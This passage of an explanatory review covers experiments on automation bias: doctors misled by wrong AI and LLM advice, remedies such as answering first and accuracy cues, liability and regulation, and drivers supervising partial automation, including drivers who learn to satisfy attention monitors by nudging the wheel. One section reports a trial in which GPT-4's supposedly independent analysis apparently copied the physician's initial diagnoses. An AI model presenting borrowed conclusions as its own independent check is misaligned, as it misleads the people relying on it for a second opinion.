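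Babic and colleagues suggest an independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. Waiting for the investigation could delay a warning about a dangerous device, so it might be better to file the report at once and add the findings later. Investigators would also need the software's logs, so hospitals would have to keep them long enough. The London patient and the nurse found the false summary only after the screening invitation had gone out, and a log kept for only a few days might already have been deleted by then.

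## Experiments on doctors and patients who receive wrong AI advice

In an experiment, unlike after most injuries, researchers know exactly what advice the doctor saw and whether it was right.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 27 radiologists saw simulated AI suggestions. They were asked to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which Sánchez notes was meant to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

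| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well. The very experienced radiologists were therefore better at recognising when the AI was wrong, not more suspicious of it in general. A review of other studies, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

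The 60-point gap among the inexperienced radiologists overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it compares them with right suggestions rather than with unaided reading. If, for example, these radiologists would have rated 55% of the images correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 25 points and wrong ones lowered it by 35.

The eye-tracking experiment used in the earlier break-even calculation did measure how well readers performed without AI. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI program. The AI did not mark 14 of the cancers. Sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% to 39%, so a typical reader found about ten of them alone and five or six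 with the AI.

However, the readers did better with the AI on 14 healthy cases where it had raised a false alarm. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so a typical reader correctly cleared three of these cases alone and five or six with the AI. They would have cleared fewer with the AI if they had blindly trusted every mark.

One possible explanation is that readers were still following the AI. It gave each marked spot a suspicion score out of 100 and displayed those that scored at least 10. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three places, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

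The readers may also have become more reluctant to call anyone back for further tests. They all used the AI in the second round, so any general change between the rounds would look like an effect of the AI. Greater reluctance would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened here. The 26 cancers that the AI marked can help test this explanation, because general reluctance would have made readers miss more of those too.

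The eye-tracking data suggest that the readers mostly kept looking. When the AI had missed a cancer, they fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 when working alone. Their rate of fixation was about 6% lower, while the share of cancers they found fell by almost half. This pattern fits automation bias better than complacency, although an average over a whole case cannot show whether a reader looked at the tumour itself.

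The researchers advise makers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms. They also warn against adding more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. A maker would need a more accurate program to do both, since greater sensitivity alone could add marks.

### Wrong advice from an LLM

In 2025, Ihsan Qazi's team ran a trial in Pakistan to test whether doctors trained in AI would catch an LLM's errors (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

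The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, which included evaluating LLM output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group could see the original recommendations, while the other could see versions with serious errors in three cases. About 70% of each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the altered advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases would be about 28 points.

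A larger experiment found an even greater effect. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 study in which 225 physicians worked through written cases from neurological intensive care. When the researchers steered the AI's advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

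Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong advice would have this effect, whether it came from a person or a machine. Qazi's trial can't test this objection, because all the wrong advice in it came from ChatGPT. Researchers would need a control group that received the same wrong advice, in the same words, from a supposed human colleague. If that group did just as badly, the doctors' mistake would be to trust advice too much in general, and "automation bias" would be a misleading name for it.

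Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already run such a comparison with chest X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases with written advice, which was wrong in two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the doctors believed it came from an AI and the others believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

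Wrong advice made both the radiologists and the other doctors much less accurate, and its supposed source made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but it affected their diagnoses about as much either way. Individual doctors varied a good deal. About 28% of the radiologists got both of the cases with wrong advice right, and about the same share got both wrong. Among the other doctors, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong.

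This is good evidence for the objection, at least for short diagnostic advice. But the experiment did not test the long, fluent answers that LLMs write, which might persuade doctors more than a colleague's brief opinion.

Even if the objection is right, wrong advice from AI could do more harm in practice than wrong advice from a colleague. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors typically look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, whereas software may give its answer first. A popular LLM can also repeat the same mistake to thousands of people, while a colleague's misconception reaches only the doctors who ask that colleague.

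A second control group, with no advice, would show how many doctors would have made the same mistake anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) included such a group. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it ran in the background without showing the doctor its suggestions.

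When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, after adjustment. Doctors who couldn't see it gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, so seeing the suggestion may explain only about 17 of the 55.8 percentage points. Even that difference could be due to chance, because there were only about 100 such consultations.

The shared errors may have occurred partly because the assistant knew only what it heard in the conversation. If the doctor never asked about a symptom, neither of them knew about it. The assistant did suggest questions, and it helped overall. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

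### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

Many medical LLM tools list their sources so that doctors can check the answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors use the sources well. They built CORA, a tool that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages behind its answer.

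Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone before seeing CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They then judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and either kept or changed their own. The researchers had not told them that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

The share of correct answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with CORA than without it. The published counts imply this breakdown:

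| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians did worse with its help than it did alone. This was mostly because they turned down good advice. They kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA was right, and gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining the oesophagus also made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases after disregarding a correct suggestion from the AI.

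The 17 abandoned answers are still a concern because 15 of them came from cases where the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's wrong answer. Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of those 23 cases, compared with 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no passage supported CORA's answer. None of the passages could have shown that a wrong answer was right. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

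With only 23 decisions, the true rate at which physicians keep their own answer could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer might have rated the passages more generously. To find out whether citations cause the deference, researchers would have to randomly attach supporting, irrelevant and contradictory passages to right and wrong answers.

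The rate of overreliance in this experiment also depends on which decisions are counted. Physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 2% of all decisions. They did so in 35% of the decisions where they had been right and CORA wrong, and in 65% of those where a passage also seemed to support CORA's answer. The 2% figure is low partly because CORA was usually right.

Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in microscope images, gave up right answers after wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%. The paper cites rates of 6% to 11% from other specialties. Time pressure did not make experts give up right answers more often, but it did push the resulting estimates further from the truth. The experts also relied more on the AI when they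 had less time.

### Outcomes that contradict the AI

In a clinic, doctors sometimes see whether a patient gets better, and might learn from this that the software is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn this way in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

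The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

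| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Following the labels also made the physicians less likely to discover that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only about three untreated for comparison. They left about 13 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, and their average rating for that group was almost exactly right.

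Some of the error may have little to do with AI. The ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have judged the drug by how many treated patients got better, without accounting for those who would have recovered without it. But this does not explain why they gave lower ratings for the "less sensitive" patients, who recovered just as often when treated.

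In an earlier version of the study, similar labels misled members of the public in the same way, even though the researchers did not attribute the labels to an AI. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, as does the finding that physicians who viewed AI more favourably did not follow the labels more closely.

Trusting the labels at first was also fairly reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease. Real doctors know more about their patients, but they rarely see 60 similar cases in a row with immediate results, so they might find it even harder to notice a wrong classification.

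### Patients who leave out what the model needs

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

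When the researchers gave the LLMs the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. The models chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on their own, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time.

The transcripts show some of the reasons. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined, the participant's first message gave only part of the information. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but the model told one to rest in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The models named a relevant condition in at least roughly two-thirds of conversations, which means many users must have received the right answer and not passed it on.

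Overreliance therefore explains only part of these failures. A user who leaves out a symptom leaves the model without context it needs, and one who ignores a correct suggestion is relying on the model too little. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. The participants were also reading about an imaginary illness. Someone who is actually ill might describe their symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened or confused to do so.

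### Remedies

Dratsch has suggested showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Researchers have tested versions of the first two, as well as having doctors give their own answer before they see the AI's.

#### Explanations

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help doctors notice that an AI has relied on something irrelevant. They showed 457 US hospital clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, some with predictions from deliberately biased models. One model tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction, and for the biased models these parts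 were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, but the gap between these two drops could easily be due to chance. The explanations contained a clue to the fault, but most clinicians did not benefit from it.

Written explanations may work better, at least when the advice is good. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors gained the most when the LLM's answer came with step-by-step reasoning. Neither a plain answer nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly helped compared with no advice. But the results for CORA suggest that supporting material can make a wrong answer more convincing, so researchers need to test explanations of wrong advice separately.

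#### Training

Wrong advice misled many of the physicians in Qazi's first trial even though they had 20 hours of training, so such a course is not enough to prevent these errors. The training may still have reduced them, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

#### Answering first

A doctor who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared doctors who answered first with doctors who saw the AI's answer first. They gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 that showed where its analysis and the physician's agreed and disagreed.

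Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The three-point difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

The order also affected the AI. In a sample of cases where the physician answered first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, this happened in 3% of cases. The AI was probably borrowing from the physician, which would make its analysis little protection against the physician's errors. Developers could avoid this by having the software complete its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

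The trial does not show whether answering first protects against wrong advice, because the researchers did not insert errors and the AI alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it. In the CORA experiment, physicians always answered first, but when they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their answer about a third of the time.

#### Accuracy cues

Qazi's team tried a more direct remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half the recommendations contained deliberate errors, the same share as in the first trial. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from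 three LLMs from different families.

The group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The cues are the most promising of these remedies because the experiment tested them on wrong advice and found a clear benefit. A hospital could also add them without requiring much more of doctors' time on each case.

The benefit in practice depends on whether the other LLMs detect the mistake. In this trial the researchers inserted the errors, so the LLMs that rated the advice were not especially likely to make the same ones. A real mistake might come from a gap in medical knowledge common to all the models, or from a symptom that nobody typed in. All three might then approve the advice, and a green light could make the doctor trust it more. Researchers could test this by repeating the trial with mistakes that ChatGPT made on its own.

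### Malpractice suits and the incentive to agree

Doctors also have to consider what will happen if they wrongly overrule the AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, in which members of the public judged two fictional malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

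Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains that researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of a case, including one without AI and some that gave the AI's error rates. When the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Participants were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had also missed the problem. Fewer ruled against the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong.

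Jurors can reasonably consider a correct AI warning, since a doctor who was warned had more reason to look again. But jurors see only cases that ended badly. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and five of the patients have cancer. A radiologist who dismisses all 100 warnings is right 95 times, but only the other five patients could sue over a missed cancer. Knowing the AI's error rate helps jurors take the false alarms into account.

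When an AI warning seems doubtful, the safest choice for the doctor may be to order another scan. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which costs money and makes patients anxious. But when the AI finds nothing, a radiologist who also finds nothing has some legal protection because the two agree, and so has less reason to search for a tumour the AI may have missed. The eye-tracking experiment suggests that a careful search matters most in these cases.

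The size of this effect in real courts is uncertain, because jurors there hear from expert witnesses and discuss the case. There are also few precedents. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama about software that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

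In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Its example is a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the doctor may have no way to verify. The argument is strong in that situation, because careful checking would not have revealed the missing context. It is weaker where the doctor could have found the error by looking at the scan, because complete protection would remove one reason to look. Bernstein's team has found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, which would encourage the checking that patients need.

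### What EU and US rules assume about human review

The EU's AI Act, as Vinas and colleagues describe it, relies on people to oversee AI in high-risk areas such as healthcare and to accept or reject its output. Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which it calls automation bias. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had probably received more preparation than most overseers will, but being aware of this bias did not protect them well.

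In the US, the FDA exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. CORA shows a problem with this condition. It displays the passages behind each answer, and the physicians had to assess every passage before giving their final answer, which is more than most busy doctors would do. But they still often accepted a wrong answer when a passage seemed to support it.

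Both sets of rules are right to require that doctors be able to review a system's recommendations, because a doctor who cannot see the reasons for a recommendation is unlikely to find a mistake in it. But AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that human review works only if people review effectively and consistently, which they sometimes do not. Regulators could ask for evidence of how well people review. Chanda and colleagues propose that makers of such tools report results separately for cases where the doctor and the system disagree, especially those where the system is wrong.

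The FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new regulatory framework. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. A test of human review need not be a great burden, because the CORA experiment took each physician only about 20 to 30 minutes. But makers would have to include more wrong answers than occur naturally, since the physician was right and the system wrong in only 48 of the 736 decisions in that experiment.

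## Experiments on drivers who supervise automation

Doctors in the experiments on wrong AI advice usually had several minutes for each case. A driver supervising partial automation may have only a few seconds to correct the car's mistake, and the car may give no sign that it has made one.

### What a takeover demands

Suppose a car with partial automation is following a van on a highway, and the van changes lanes to avoid a stopped car. The driver has to notice the change, look at it, understand that the automation isn't responding, decide whether to brake or steer, and then act. Before acting, the driver may have to put down a phone and move a hand to the wheel or a foot to the brake.

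At 70 mph, a car travels about 103 feet each second. On the NTSB's assumptions about hard braking, it then needs about 184 feet to stop. If the stopped car is 400 feet away when it comes into view, the outcome depends on the driver's delay:

| Delay before braking | Distance travelled in that time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 103 feet | Stops with 113 feet to spare |
| 2 seconds | 205 feet | Stops with 10 feet to spare |
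| 3 seconds | 308 feet | Hits the stopped car at about 53 mph |
| 4 seconds | 411 feet | Hits the stopped car at 70 mph, before braking |

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, measured from the alert or event to their first action. They reacted faster when they had less time, averaging 2.25 seconds in urgent situations. That is still slightly too long for the driver in the example to stop.

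The same analysis compared conditions within studies to find out what makes people slower or faster:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Having had one's eyes closed | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Looking at something else, hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| An alert asking the driver to take over | 0.58 seconds shorter |
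| An alert with sound instead of only a visual one | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| A second takeover instead of a first | 1.00 second shorter |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is better established, and at 70 mph it adds about 137 feet to the distance the car travels.

These averages probably make supervising a car look easier than it is. In 486 of the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the car prompted the driver to take over. In San Antonio, the Ford warned its driver to watch the road but never warned him about the stopped Honda. A driver in that position has to notice the problem without help, which most of these studies did not test.

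Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times typically have a long tail, with some drivers needing far more time than the average. Drivers also need time after their first action to complete a safe takeover. In the experiments the review compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to act, but the researchers' recommended warning times allowed about another 6 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers almost 890 feet in that total time. Those recommendations are for more automated cars, whose drivers may look away until the car alerts them, while drivers using a Level 2 system are not guaranteed such a warning.

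A quick reaction does not always keep the car in its lane. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator experiment in which the automation reached its limit in a curve. All 32 drivers moved into the oncoming lane. Their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, partly because they first had to put their hands on the wheel.

Steering by hand may also prepare a driver to avoid an obstacle. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment in which drivers with automatic steering looked farther ahead than drivers who steered by hand. But after they took over to avoid an obstacle, their driving was less stable and they came closer to a collision.

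### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

A driver who is watching the road may still not step in. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people on a test track supervised an automated Volvo that seemed highly reliable. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same drives in more detail.

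A safety driver in the back seat imitated the automation, following another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The researchers had told participants to supervise continuously and warned them that the system could not handle some situations, such as objects in the lane. Participants who looked away too long or too often received a reminder.

After 30 minutes, the car ahead suddenly changed lanes and revealed either a stationary balloon car or a garbage bag about 60 metres away, which the Volvo would reach in about three seconds. Participants could have seen the object earlier from the top of a small rise, before the car ahead hid it again. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

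Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object, although they were looking at it. None of the 21 braked, about half never began to steer, and about a third never put a hand on the wheel.

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers expected the car to act. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said that, despite the instructions, they had expected it to. All 21 drivers who crashed also reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle the situation, and none of the 26 drivers who reported low trust crashed.

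Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to brake let an obstacle ahead fill more of their view before they act. The typical high-trust driver began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for the typical low-trust driver.

But the researchers asked about trust after the event, and drivers who had just hit a balloon car may have been more inclined to say that the automation should have dealt with it. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust, 25 avoided the object, so high trust alone was not enough to cause a crash. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour, so they may have been less aware of what was happening when the object appeared.

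Even so, a mistaken expectation is the most convincing explanation for why some drivers looked straight at the object and did nothing. An ordinary owner could form the same expectation after repeatedly seeing the car slow for stopped traffic.

The experiment does not show how much of the danger came from automation, because all 76 drivers were supervising it and none met the same object while driving manually.

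### Long glances and rare hazards

Some of the best-known evidence on inattention comes from studies without automation. In Horrey and Wickens (2007), *In-Vehicle Glance Duration*, people drove a simulator themselves while using a display inside the car. Glances at the display that lasted 1.6 seconds or longer made up 22% of the total but accounted for 86% of crashes. A long glance was about 22 times as likely to lead to a crash as a shorter one.

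In this experiment, average glance length was a poor guide to safety because most of the danger came from a minority of long glances. Ford's driver monitoring system waited five seconds before giving a warning, which allowed glances three times as long as Horrey and Wickens's threshold. Automation may also make long glances more common, but this study can't show whether it does.

Drivers may also miss hazards because hazards are rare. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed people dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. People missed 36.6% of the hazards when 10% of the clips contained one, and 56.9% when 1% did.

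In the researchers' other experiments, people were mostly just as able to tell hazardous clips from safe ones when hazards were rare. They seemed to need stronger evidence before reporting a hazard, so they also raised fewer false alarms. Telling people about this tendency and asking them to resist it made no significant difference. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) found the same problem even with very dangerous hazards.

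The 56.9% figure is not an estimate of how many hazards drivers miss, because nobody in the experiment was driving or supervising automation, and a driver usually sees a hazard for longer than a third of a second. Each person also saw only five hazards in the 1% session, so one miss changed that person's score by 20 percentage points.

The effect also depended on feedback. In an earlier experiment, people missed 39.7% of hazards when 4% of clips contained one and 18.2% when half did. When the researchers stopped telling people after each clip whether they were right, the gap nearly disappeared: people missed 26.6% when hazards were rare and 23.6% when they were common. Drivers get some feedback, because they can often tell when they braked for no reason. A driver supervising a good system may get a lot of it, because each time the car handles a hazard, the driver can see that stepping in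 was unnecessary. This could make drivers slower to act, but researchers would have to test it with automation.

### How drivers change over weeks

A half-hour experiment cannot show what happens after a driver has used a system for a month. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people in the Boston area Volvos with Pilot Assist, the company's partial automation system, for four weeks. Participants could choose when to use it. The journal version appeared in September 2025.

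Researchers from the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used video to record how often drivers did something else that required their eyes and hands, such as using a phone or eating. The carmaker updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided participants into three groups. These are the shares of highway driving time that each group spent on such tasks:

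| Group | Without automation, weeks 1–2 | Without automation, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

At first, drivers in groups A and B spent less time on other tasks with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted, which suggests that they were wary of it. The share of time they spent on other tasks with the system on then more than tripled. Group C was busy with other tasks about a third of the time from the start.

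The increases in groups A and B are weak evidence of growing complacency because they are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total and group B for about 36 minutes. If one driver had eaten a long meal at the wheel, those percentages could have changed considerably. The increase in group A could easily be due to chance, and its final percentage was only slightly higher than during unassisted driving. Group A also supplied the data for IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, so its results do not independently confirm that earlier study.

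Group C provides much more evidence, with almost 26 hours of driving with Pilot Assist. In the first two weeks, its drivers were clearly more occupied with other tasks when they used the system. But they may have turned it on because they wanted to use their phones, or because the road was easy. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly choose the trips on which the system is available.

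These tasks are also an imperfect measure of inattention. Group C spent 9% of its recorded time holding a phone, but a person can hold a phone while watching the road. The study is fairly good evidence that people do other things more while using partial automation, and weaker evidence that this habit grows over a month.

### Learning to satisfy the monitor

Drivers can also learn what a monitoring system requires and do only that. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study of 14 people who had never used partial automation before driving a Tesla with Autopilot. Many soon learned how long they could wait before the car reminded them to pay attention. They touched the wheel in time to stop the warnings from escalating, then went back to what they were doing.

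According to GM Authority's *Motorists Multitasking While Using Partial AV Systems, IIHS Study Shows* (2024), drivers in the IIHS study covered 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. IIHS president David Harkey said that if carmakers train people to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, people will do that.

But some of the 3,858 warnings may have gone to attentive drivers. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports complaints from Tesla users that the car warned them to hold the wheel when they were already holding it. The sensor responds to force on the wheel, so it can miss a hand resting lightly there. Attentive drivers who get such warnings may start nudging the wheel to stop them, as inattentive drivers do, and the car cannot distinguish the two groups by the nudge.

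### Remedies

#### Escalating alerts

In Victor and colleagues' experiments, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter of drivers still crashed. Drivers cannot learn from a reminder to look ahead that the car has failed to detect an obstacle.

Escalating reminders to drivers may help with other failures. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 test by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored visual reminders then had to hold the wheel. These drivers did better when the car began to drift out of its lane without warning.

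In the Boston study, group C drove cars with hands-on-wheel warnings that became more urgent in colour and sound. This group was the most distracted, but that doesn't show that the warnings failed. Its members also drove more, and their training had emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups' training emphasised its limits.

A warning about a hazard would probably do more than a reminder to pay attention, because it could correct a driver's belief that the car will act. But the car can only warn about hazards it detects, and unreliable warnings may be less effective. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) reports that people responded to a correctly timed warning in 0.28 seconds when every video contained a hazard, but in 1.67 seconds when only half did. These results come from separate experiments that differed in other ways, so the size of the gap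 is uncertain.

#### Lockouts

A lockout temporarily prevents a driver who keeps ignoring warnings from using the automation. This gives drivers a stronger reason to comply. None of the experiments described here tested a lockout.

The value of a lockout would depend on what the car measures. If nudging the wheel is enough to avoid a lockout, drivers have more reason to learn when to nudge it. Some Tesla users who complained about false warnings also said the system switched itself off as a result, so attentive drivers could be locked out too.

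#### Cameras and steering-wheel sensors

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not prevent crashes on the test track. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it hit the object (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to (26%). The requirement did not make drivers steer earlier either. Holding the wheel could still help in a curve, where a driver may not have time to reach for it, or if the car suddenly steers the wrong way.

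A camera tracks the driver's gaze instead, but the drivers who crashed on the test track were watching the road, and a camera would have recorded them as doing so. Darkness, glare or an object in front of the driver's face can also interfere with the camera.

Cameras might be more useful if they assessed behaviour over a longer period. An analysis of the half hour before the test-track crashes found three warning signs: drivers looked at the road ahead too little, stared too fixedly at its centre, or responded slowly to reminders. A monitoring system could look for all three and intervene before a crash. However, the researchers already knew who had crashed when they identified these signs. They would need to test them on new drivers to see how many careful people the system would wrongly flag.

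#### Shared steering

Some partial automation systems stay on when the driver makes a small steering correction, while others stop steering and may need the driver to turn them back on. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners of cars with these systems. Ford's and Nissan's systems allowed shared steering, while General Motors' and Tesla's did not. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers may be less willing to intervene if they have to keep turning the system back on.

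This is plausible, but the survey recorded owners' statements rather than their behavior. The brands also differ in other ways, and people who like to stay involved may choose certain brands. Shared steering is clearly not enough, because both 2024 crashes that the NTSB investigated involved Ford's system.

#### Making the automation the backup

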